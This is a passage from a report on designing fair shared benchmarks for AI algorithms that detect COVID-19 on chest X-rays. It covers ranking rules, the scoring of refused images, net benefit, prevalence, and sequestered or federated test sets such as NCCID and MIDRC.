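Only four of the 24 papers using traditional machine learning in Roberts and colleagues' review reported calibration. Ikenoue and colleagues tested Ali-M3's calibration and found no significant mismatch (P = 0.156). However, 47% of their patients with symptoms were infected, so the scores would probably be too high in a department with a prevalence of 15%. Moons and colleagues say an appropriate evaluation should cover calibration, and Collins and colleagues ask researchers who rebalance their data to report any later recalibration.

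### Reporting results and assigning ranks

A benchmark should publish the full two-by-two table for every algorithm so that readers can calculate accuracy or precision at any prevalence. The 2015 version of STARD already included such a table, but many of the studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* gave too few figures to reconstruct one.

Organisers should also report results by hospital and subgroup, with confidence intervals. An average of 80% could mean 80% at every hospital, or 90% at three and 50% at the fourth. Useful subgroups include age, ethnicity, need for oxygen, days since the first symptoms and, for the controls, the final diagnosis. Collins and colleagues ask for confidence intervals for key subgroups, and Tejani and colleagues want developers to identify the groups in which a model worked best and worst. Neither checklist specifies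 which groups to use or how large they must be. With 50 positives in a subgroup, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so organisers should not rank algorithms within a subgroup that small.

Two algorithms should share a rank when the difference between their scores is within the margin of error. This needs a precise rule, because ties don't always form neat groups. Suppose A scores 103, B 99 and C 95, and only differences above 6 are significant. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C. One solution is to give each algorithm a rank of one plus the number of algorithms significantly better than it. A and B then share first place and C is second. BIAS leaves the ranking method to the organisers, provided they describe and justify it.

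QUADAS-C is a separate tool for judging comparisons between tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that users of QUADAS-C check whether all patients had both tests or were randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. The tool is not intended for indirect comparisons, such as those between algorithms that different groups tested on different patients.

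### Baselines and refused cases

A shared benchmark should require an algorithm to beat simpler methods. Comparing it with radiologists who read the same X-rays without the swab results shows whether it adds anything to existing practice. Comparing it with a score based on symptoms, temperature and oxygen level shows whether the image was needed. Coppock and colleagues used a questionnaire to make a similar comparison for voice recordings.

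Some programs refuse to score an image, usually because its quality is poor. If the benchmark leaves those cases out, an algorithm can raise its score by refusing the difficult ones. Take a program that refuses 20 of 100 infected patients and 20 of 100 uninfected ones. Of the rest, it detects 76 of the infected and clears 72 of the uninfected:

| How the benchmark counts refusals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
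|---|---|---|
| **Leaves them out** | 95% | 90% |
| **As positive calls** | 96% | 72% |
| **As negative calls** | 76% | 92% |

The rule for scoring refusals should match how the hospital would handle them. A department that isolates patients until it knows more would treat a refusal as a positive result. The same rule should apply to programs that filter images beforehand, such as the one that removed normal-looking X-rays from the input to Zhang and colleagues' model.

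### One ranking or several

A single ranking is easy to use and gives developers a clear target, but they may neglect everything else, as the STOIC2021 winner apparently neglected COVID-19 detection. Several rankings cover more aspects of performance, but they also give more algorithms a chance to come first by luck, and developers can advertise whichever ranking suits them.

Averaging several measures, as Harkness and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. Some of the measures overlap, and no hospital has a reason to value them all equally.

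Net benefit is a better way to combine the two kinds of error, because its weight has a clinical meaning. It is the number of infected patients detected minus the weighted number of false alarms, where the weight is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of detecting one infected patient. If doctors would accept isolating up to nine uninfected patients to catch one infected patient, the weight is 1/9. Moons and colleagues and Collins and colleagues both include clinical usefulness among the things to evaluate, but the organisers have to choose the weight.

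The weight can decide the winner. The table compares two invented algorithms with a policy of isolating everyone, in net benefit per 1,000 patients:

| Prevalence and cost of a false alarm | A (sensitivity 90%, specificity 60%) | B (sensitivity 75%, specificity 90%) | Isolate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15% infected, cost 1/9** | 97 | 103 | 56 |
| **15% infected, cost 1/19** | 117 | 108 | 105 |
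| **50% infected, cost 1/9** | 428 | 369 | 444 |

B is better if a false alarm counts 1/9 as much as a missed case, but A is better if it counts 1/19 as much. A hospital with plenty of isolation rooms and one with hardly any could reasonably prefer different algorithms. The most sensible compromise is probably to publish one main ranking for each clinical question, using a weight fixed in advance, along with the counts, so that a hospital can apply its own weight.

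### Natural or balanced prevalence

The last row of the table is relevant to a disagreement between the guidelines and some reviewers over whether test data should have balanced classes. Moons and colleagues ask whether researchers who corrected for unequal class sizes then evaluated the model on uncorrected data. Roberts and colleagues treated balance as a strength and noted that only four of 32 diagnostic papers had a test set that was both large and balanced.

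A balanced set supplies more positives for the same number of images, and a program that calls everything negative scores only 50% accuracy on it. But it distorts any measure that depends on prevalence. If a false positive counts 1/9 as much as a missed case, B is better than A at a prevalence of 15%, but at 50% A is better than B, and isolating everyone is better than using either.

Much of the argument for balancing a test set is an argument for including enough positives. A test set with 27 positives among 1,703 cases is poor because it has too few positives, and discarding controls until only 27 remained would make it worse.

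Organisers who can't process every control can keep all the positives and a random sample of the controls, then weight the sampled controls to represent the full set. With 1,200 positives and 6,800 controls, for example, they could keep 2,400 controls and count each one 2.83 times. For a specificity of 75%, the margin of error would rise from 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. The sample has to be random because hand-picked controls would change the case mix, and no weight could correct that.

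### One global test set or regional ones

Testing every algorithm on the same global set of patients shows which ones work in more than one country. Regional sets can reflect the different problems hospitals face. Where tuberculosis is common, doctors have to distinguish it from COVID-19, while elsewhere they may more often confuse COVID-19 with heart failure. Scanners also differ, as does how ill people are when they reach a hospital.

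The evidence is mixed. AD3D-MIL's rank changed between China and Germany, but the best models in Xu and colleagues' comparison led in most countries.

Splitting 1,200 positives evenly among four regional benchmarks would leave 300 in each. Under the earlier assumptions, that is enough to compare two algorithms but only half of what ten require. A common protocol with regional results therefore seems better than separate benchmarks. Organisers can rank algorithms on the pooled data and publish each region's results alongside the ranking, so that a hospital can rule out an algorithm that fails in its own region.

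### A worked specification for an emergency department

The table below combines these choices into one possible design. The numbers are illustrative, and the reasons for the main ones follow the table.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Which adults with suspected COVID-19 should wait for their swab results in isolation? |
| **Sites** | 12 emergency departments, two in each of six countries |
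| **Patients** | Consecutive adults with symptoms for whom a doctor orders both a swab and a chest X-ray |
| **Enrolment** | Each department continues until it has 100 infected patients, and the whole benchmark until it has 300 controls with influenza |
| **Input** | The first frontal X-ray after arrival, and nothing else |
| **Infected** | A positive RT-PCR on arrival or on a repeat swab 24 to 48 hours later |
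| **Not infected** | Both swabs negative |
| **Second swab missing** | Counts as not infected if the first was negative; a second analysis leaves these patients out |
| **Submission** | A finished program with a fixed threshold, handed in before the first patient enrols |
| **Refused X-rays** | Count as positive calls |
| **Main score** | Net benefit per 1,000 patients at 15% prevalence, with a false alarm costing 1/9 |
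| **Rank** | One plus the number of algorithms significantly better, after correcting for the number of pairs |
| **Baselines** | Two radiologists, a fixed symptom score, and isolating everyone |
| **Also published** | Two-by-two tables, sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration plots, overall and by hospital and subgroup, with 95% confidence intervals |

The 12 departments would supply 1,200 infected patients. At a prevalence of 15%, that means enrolling about 8,000 people, or 670 per department. The target of 1,200 is higher than the 600 positives calculated earlier for ten algorithms because that calculation assumed sensitivities of 90% and 95%, which X-ray algorithms are unlikely to reach on realistic patients. Cochrane's pooled estimate for X-rays is 73%. If two algorithms have sensitivities of 75% and 80% and disagree on 15% of the infected patients, telling them apart takes about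 470 positives. Comparing every pair among ten algorithms takes about 1,000, and the other 200 allow for missing swabs and unusable images.

With 1,200 positives, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. At a single department with 100 positives, the margin is 8 points. Results by hospital can therefore show a large drop in sensitivity at one site, but they can't rank algorithms whose sensitivities at that site are close.

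To calculate the main score, the organisers average each algorithm's sensitivity and specificity over the 12 departments and apply the formula:

score = 150 × sensitivity − 850 × (1 − specificity) / 9

An algorithm with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 80% would score 117 − 18.9, or about 98. Isolating everyone would score 56. Radiologists who matched Cochrane's pooled estimates for X-rays would score about 84. Raising sensitivity by five percentage points adds 7.5 points to the score, as much as raising specificity by about eight percentage points. Emergency doctors should agree on this relative weighting before the test begins.

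The organisers can test which differences are significant by bootstrapping, resampling patients within each department. The result applies only to these 12 departments. Resampling whole departments as well would give a wider interval that better reflects how the ranking might change elsewhere.

Instead of all 8,000 X-rays, the radiologists could read a random sample of 600 positives and 1,200 controls, which would take each of them about 30 hours at one minute per image. They should give each X-ray a score as well as a yes or no, so that the organisers can compare the radiologists with the algorithms at the same specificity.

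The main weakness of this design is how long it takes. A department with ten eligible patients a day would need a little over two months at a prevalence of 15%, and about four months at 8%. During that time the virus or the patients may change, and developers will have newer versions of their algorithms. Collecting archived X-rays would be faster, but the organisers would lose the fixed schedule of repeat swabs and the guarantee that no algorithm had trained on the images.

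The 15% disagreement rate is also a guess. The organisers can check it once the first few hundred infected patients have enrolled, by counting how often pairs of algorithms disagree without looking at which one is right. If the rate is 25%, comparing ten algorithms would require about 1,700 infected patients instead of 1,000, and each department would have to keep enrolling until it had at least 140.

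## Who could hold and run the benchmark when hospitals cannot release their data?

The emergency-department design needs about 8,000 X-rays from 12 departments in six countries, and many of those hospitals could not publish their patients' scans. They may not have to, because ranking the algorithms requires only their scores on the scans. Organisers can publish the scans and let developers do the scoring, gather the scans at a central body that runs the algorithms, or leave the scans in the hospitals and send the algorithms there.

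### Three ways to run the same test

For a public test set, hospitals remove patients' names and numbers and post the scans online. Developers download them, run their own programs and report the scores.

Developers never see a sequestered test set:

1. Hospitals remove names and numbers from the scans and send them to a central body with the swab results.
2. The central body labels every case by the same rule and keeps the set hidden.
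3. A developer submits a finished program, usually as a container, which is a package holding the program and everything it needs to run.
4. The central body runs the container on a computer with no internet connection and returns only the scores.

In federated evaluation, the scans stay where they are:

1. The organisers send every hospital the same labelling rule and the same software for preparing scans.
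2. Each hospital labels its own cases.
3. Each hospital receives every developer's container and runs it.
4. The hospitals return the scores, and the organisers combine them.

| | Public | Sequestered | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | Anyone can copy the scans, and nobody can recall them | Scans leave the hospital, but only for one body under contract | Scans stay in the hospital, though very small counts could still identify someone |
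| **Cheating** | Developers can train on the test cases or report only their best attempt | Difficult if the number of submissions is limited | Difficult for developers, but organisers can't easily check each hospital's work |
| **Cost** | Low once the scans are online | Staff, storage and computing at one body | Staff and computing at every hospital |
| **Label consistency** | One rule, which outsiders can check | One rule, which the central body can check | Hospitals may apply the rule differently |
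| **Commercial developers** | Can take part if the licence allows it | Must trust one body with their program | Must trust every hospital with their program |

Federated evaluation protects the scans best but takes the most work. With 10 algorithms and 12 departments, the organisers would have to get 120 installations running instead of 10.

### A public collection in Spain

BIMCV-COVID19+ is a public collection from hospitals in Spain's Valencia region. Its first release, in 2020, had X-rays and CT scans from 1,311 infected patients, and later releases were larger. A companion collection covers patients who tested negative. Researchers can download the images, so Zhang and colleagues could test their Detroit model on patients from Valencia.

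For the same reason, the collection can no longer serve as a fair test set for new algorithms. Merged training datasets already include many of its images, and developers who use those datasets may not know where the images came from.

### The UK's sequestered test set

The UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) came close to being a national sequestered benchmark. It received ethics approval on 17 April 2020, according to the Health Research Authority's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) v1.0*. It held 45,635 X-rays from 19,700 patients at 26 hospital centres by the time Harkness and colleagues used it.

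*An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes how software removed patients' identities before the images left the hospital. The database team then assigned each patient at random to a training set or a validation set. Approved researchers could use the training set. NHSX, then the health service's digital agency, kept the validation set to check products before the health service bought them.

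In 2021 NHSX's AI laboratory and its partners tested five algorithms, from a research team, a global company and three start-ups. For each algorithm, they selected cases that were not in its training data and ran it on them in a cloud system that protected the developer's code. They then carried out statistical tests they had chosen in advance and sent the developer the results (NHS England's *NCCID case study setting standards for testing artificial intelligence*).

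The exercise showed that companies will submit products to a public body. It did not produce a ranking, because the team chose cases to suit each algorithm's intended use and may therefore have tested the five on different patients. NHS England's account also gives no scores, so a hospital can't use it to choose between the algorithms.

The NCCID data would also fall short of the emergency-department design in several ways:

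- **Selection.** Hospitals contributed all their patients with positive swabs but only a smaller sample of those with negative ones, so the database does not show the natural prevalence.
- **Controls.** To spare busy staff, the database team asked for little more than the swab date and result for patients who tested negative. Organisers therefore couldn't report how often an algorithm mistakes influenza or heart failure for COVID-19.
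- **Dates.** Some hospitals wrote the day first and others the month, and Cushnan and colleagues' cleaning software couldn't resolve every case. If "03/04" means 3 April but someone reads it as 4 March, an X-ray from the day of a positive swab appears to come 30 days later. That is outside the window Harkness and colleagues used, so the X-ray would count as negative.

Companies, academics and clinicians could apply to use the NCCID's training set. A committee judged each application on its scientific merit, likely benefit to patients and security, and a research group based at a hospital could apply only if that hospital contributed data (NHSX's *National COVID-19 Chest Image Database (NCCID)*). Approval covered only COVID-19 research and lasted a year, with the option to renew (NHS England's *How patient data is used in the NCCID*). All licences were to end when the emergency legal notice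 behind the database lapsed, so a permanent benchmark would need a more durable legal basis.

It is unclear whether the NHS still tests algorithms on the validation set. NHS England's *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) privacy notice*, last edited in June 2026, describes the validation programme in the present tense. But it also gives February 2022 as a possible time limit for keeping Scottish data, so parts of it are old.

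### The American sequestered test set

The US counterpart is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which three American medical societies started in August 2020 with federal funding. By spring 2024 it had received 309,270 imaging studies and released 172,889 of them, according to MIDRC's *Real world assessment of AI performance towards accelerating development and clinical deployment* (2024). Registered users can download the open part of the collection under a data use agreement.

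MIDRC holds back about 20% of its data for testing, or roughly 62,000 studies if that share applies to everything it had received. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the data are divided. MIDRC groups incoming patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then randomly assigns about a fifth of each group to the held-back set. All of a patient's images go to the same set, which prevents leakage between the two.

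MIDRC can draw a different test set from the hidden cases for each clinical question. MIDRC would report only summary results, so developers couldn't learn which cases their algorithms got wrong. This design suits a separate ranking for each question, but MIDRC would have to test every algorithm in a ranking on the same sample.

NCCID and MIDRC both divide their data by patient, so the same hospitals supply the training and test cases. This is a weakness for ranking, because the hidden part is an internal test for developers who trained on the open part but an external test, which is usually harder, for those who trained elsewhere. MIDRC could correct this by holding back whole hospitals. Baughan and colleagues plan to vary the patient characteristics of test samples, but that would not remove the advantage of having trained on images from the same hospitals' scanners.

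By June 2026 MIDRC was "pivoting to cancer and other chronic diseases" and had a grant to add data from two sites abroad. It still keeps part of its data private for testing, which it hopes will help companies obtain regulatory approval. MIDRC therefore has the infrastructure for a COVID-19 benchmark, although COVID-19 is no longer its priority.

### Sending the algorithm to the hospital

Germany's federally funded RACOON network links the radiology departments of 36 university hospitals. The hospitals can keep data on their own systems or pool them for an approved study. Jaiswal and colleagues used scans from three of the hospitals and wrote in 2025 that the network could play a key role in preparing Germany for pandemics. However, the network has not yet run a standing public ranking of COVID-19 algorithms.

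The German university hospitals also addressed label consistency early. For their COVID-19 response, their radiology departments chose a shared electronic form with the same questions for every scan. *A reporting and analysis framework for structured evaluation* describes a trial of the form with 283 patients at eight European centres.

Without a shared form, the five institutions in Xu and colleagues' chest X-ray comparison each set their own labels, some from radiologists' readings and others from fields in routine reports. Consolidation appeared in 78% of the X-rays in one German dataset and 9% in another. The patients may have differed greatly, but the labelling probably differed greatly too.

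Xu and colleagues also show that federated evaluation is possible across countries. They ran the algorithms on site for four restricted datasets and have released software that lets developers submit new algorithms. They say that no patient's X-rays or labels need to leave an institution when these are tested. In the original study, though, one Chinese hospital did send out the labels and the algorithms' results for each image, without names. A hospital told that "only scores leave" should therefore ask whether this means one score per algorithm or one per patient.

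MedPerf, free software from the industry consortium MLCommons, lets hospitals test algorithms without releasing their data. The organisers of a benchmark supply one software container that prepares the data and another that calculates the scores, and each developer supplies a container with the algorithm. A hospital downloads all three, runs them on its own computers, and reviews the results before uploading them. The central server holds a digital fingerprint of each dataset instead of the data, so organisers can tell if a hospital has changed its cases between tests of two algorithms. In 2022 a competition on outlining brain tumours used MedPerf to test 41 algorithms at 32 institutions. MedPerf does not check whether a hospital has labelled its patients correctly.

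### Combining results without combining patients

Organisers can't tell whether one algorithm is significantly better than another from each hospital's sensitivity and specificity alone. McNemar's test also needs the number of patients that only one of the two algorithms classified correctly. Hospitals can count these themselves, and the organisers can add up the counts. Here is how three hospitals might have produced the 14 and 4 disagreements in the earlier example:

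| | Only A detects | Only B detects |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital 1** | 6 | 1 |
| **Hospital 2** | 5 | 2 |
| **Hospital 3** | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | 14 | 4 |

The totals give the same probability of about 3% as before, although no patient's result has left a hospital. But privacy rules could prevent hospitals from sharing even their counts. Cushnan and colleagues hid any category with fewer than seven people, and that rule would remove all six hospital counts.

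Each pair of hospitals could agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Nobody can then read a single hospital's count, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. Since the total of 4 is also below seven, the organisers might have to publish only the test result.

AUROC is harder to combine across hospitals. Each hospital can calculate its own, but an AUROC for all the patients together requires comparing positive patients at one hospital with negative patients at another. The emergency-department design avoids this problem because its main score averages sensitivity and specificity across the departments. Each department could also run its own bootstrap and return, say, 1,000 resampled results for every algorithm.

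Combining the two arrangements is probably the most practical option. Hospitals that can send scans would give them to a central body, which can check labels and fix technical problems once for everyone. The others would run the same containers themselves. The organisers should report the two groups' results separately at first, in case differences in how hospitals ran the test affect the scores.

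### Why a test set ages

A test set from 2020 becomes outdated as patients change and hospitals replace their scanners. Since 2020, vaccination and earlier infections have made severe pneumonia less common, new variants have changed how the disease behaves, and treatment has changed which patients reach hospital.

A change in the severity of cases could alone change an algorithm's sensitivity substantially. In the Granada results, XCEPTION NET detected 67% of severe cases, 30% of moderate ones and 6% of mild ones. If 40% of the infected patients in an old test set were severe cases, 40% moderate and 20% mild, its sensitivity on that set would be 40%. If the shares at the same hospital are now 10%, 30% and 60%, its sensitivity there would be 19%, even with the same algorithm and scanner.

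The controls change as well, because influenza was rare in some pandemic winters and later returned. More patients with a positive swab are now in hospital for something else, so an X-ray labelled positive may show heart failure.

Repeated submissions make a test set less reliable even if the patients stay the same. For example, a hidden test set might have 200 cases, half of them positive, and the organisers might report the exact accuracy of each submission. A developer could submit programs that guess at random but always give the same answer for the same image. Some would score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer could keep those, reverse the answers of those that scored below 50%, and combine them all by majority vote. After 100 submissions, the vote would be right on about 71% of the test cases but only half of new patients. With 2,000 test cases, its accuracy on the test set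 would be about 57%.

Few developers would do this deliberately, but anyone who repeatedly adjusts an algorithm and keeps the changes that raise its score is doing a milder version of it.

Organisers can limit submissions, as Boulogne and colleagues did in the STOIC2021 competition. They allowed one a week, so 100 attempts would take almost two years. Rounding the scores also helps, because it hides small differences between attempts. Neither measure helps if the cases become public. One of Xu and colleagues' German datasets became public in February 2026, so developers could train future algorithms on it.

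The other remedy is to replace the cases regularly and label each version by date, such as "2026 winter set". This keeps the test relevant but makes scores harder to compare over time. If algorithm A scored 83 on the 2024 set and B scored 80 on the 2026 set, B may still be better, because the patients in the 2026 set may be harder to diagnose.

A central body can solve this by keeping A's container and running it on the new set, if the licence allows it. Otherwise, it could run one reference algorithm on every version of the set. If the reference scored 78 in 2024 and 72 in 2026, A would have beaten it by 5 points and B by 8, which favours B. But this assumes that the new patients were equally hard for every algorithm, and AD3D-MIL's large drop in Germany shows that the assumption can fail.

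Comparing algorithms across versions also requires more cases, because the algorithms are not tested on the same ones. Under the earlier assumptions, telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 95% takes 435 positive cases in each version, instead of 280 in a single shared set.

### Why hospitals and companies might refuse

A hospital that joins has to find eligible patients, check dates and swab results, and answer for any breach of privacy, while most of the benefit goes to others. *Towards nationally curated data archives for clinical radiology* also lists incompatible computer systems and a lack of reporting standards among the usual obstacles. NCCID gives hospitals a reason to take part by requiring their research groups to contribute before they can apply. Paying for the staff time would be a more direct incentive.

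A company with a product on the market risks a low public rank and may gain little from a high one. If organisers let companies see their scores privately and withdraw before publication, more companies would probably enter, but the published list would leave out low scores and make the field look better than it is. A reasonable compromise is a private practice round followed by a final test whose results the organisers always publish.

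Buyers such as health services could apply more pressure by refusing to consider any algorithm without a benchmark result, much as NHSX intended to check products before buying them. Regulatory approval is not a substitute for that result. In the context of national screening, NHS England's *Navigating the complexities in proving the real impact of AI* says that a CE mark, which indicates that a device meets European legal requirements, is not enough assurance for health service providers.

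### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects manufacturers to test their finished programs on data that are separate from the training data and represent the intended patients. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies review the clinical evidence for most such programs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

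In both places the manufacturer normally supplies its own test results. Two approved algorithms can therefore have scores from entirely different patients, the same problem as in the research papers. In slides on the FDA's website, the company Complear calls this a bilateral model because the agency reviews each manufacturer's submission separately.

Regulators could accept results from a shared test without making it compulsory. Baughan and colleagues, including a scientist from the FDA's medical device centre, suggest that MIDRC's hidden data could speed up the clinical use of algorithms "if accepted by regulating bodies". The AI Act asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it does not create one for chest imaging.

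Approval is also based on a test at one point in time. The FDA has asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. ADLM, the American laboratory medicine society, has proposed borrowing a method from its own field, in which laboratories regularly test samples whose results they don't know and an outside body checks their answers. Hospitals could do the same with a small set of hidden scans each year. This would check whether an installed algorithm still works, but a set small enough to be convenient couldn't rank algorithms that perform similarly.

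### The WHO and ITU attempt

From 2018 to 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, tried to organise international benchmarking through their Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health. Experts on different diseases worked out what data and measures a fair test would need, and the group planned to run submitted algorithms on hidden data. It produced guidance and prototype software and contributed to advice that WHO published for regulators in 2023, but it did not establish a permanent benchmark for detecting COVID-19 on chest scans.

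The two agencies could write a common protocol, but they don't own hospital scans and can't order hospitals to contribute them. *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics* (Straub, Estrada Lobato and colleagues, 2024) found that no single neutral international institution was responsible for collecting imaging and clinical data during outbreaks. It recommends giving this task to an existing multinational organisation.

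### Could a benchmark be ready early in an epidemic?

Efforts to collect imaging data during outbreaks have a discouraging record. Straub and colleagues found that the first paper on automatic detection of SARS appeared by June 2004, about 11 months after the outbreak ended, and used data from 59 patients. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a form requesting X-rays and scans ready within two weeks of the first alert in Mexico, but its analysis that November contained no imaging information. WHO's first COVID-19 form had only a checkbox for X-ray findings, which WHO removed from the next version.

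Good-quality public COVID-19 data also came late. An RSNA collection of 240 CT scans was available by December 2020, and the STOIC dataset followed in July 2021. By then, researchers had published hundreds of algorithms.

Straub and colleagues propose making curated data available within two weeks of a suspected outbreak. The software and contracts could be ready by then, but there might be too few infected patients. If the 12 emergency departments each saw ten eligible patients a day and 1% were infected, they would have about 17 positives after two weeks. An estimated sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Reaching the target of 1,200 positives would take nearly three years at that rate, compared with about two months at a prevalence of 15%.

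Developers also need the first cases for training. If organisers withhold a fifth of the first 100 positive cases for testing, as MIDRC's split would, that leaves 80 for training and only 20 for the test.

A small early test could still help reject weak algorithms. If two algorithms have sensitivities of 60% and 80% and disagree on 30% of infected patients, testing both on about 56 infected patients is enough to tell them apart. If 1% of patients are infected, the 12 departments would have that many in about seven weeks.

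Organisers could save more time by running the network every winter, with influenza as the disease to detect. Hospitals would then already have approvals, labelling rules and working software when a new virus arrived. They would need to keep enrolling controls during the outbreak, because if the controls came from earlier winters, algorithms could tell them from cases by changes in scanners or settings. Organisers could first publish a list of the algorithms that had failed, and rank the rest once there were enough patients.
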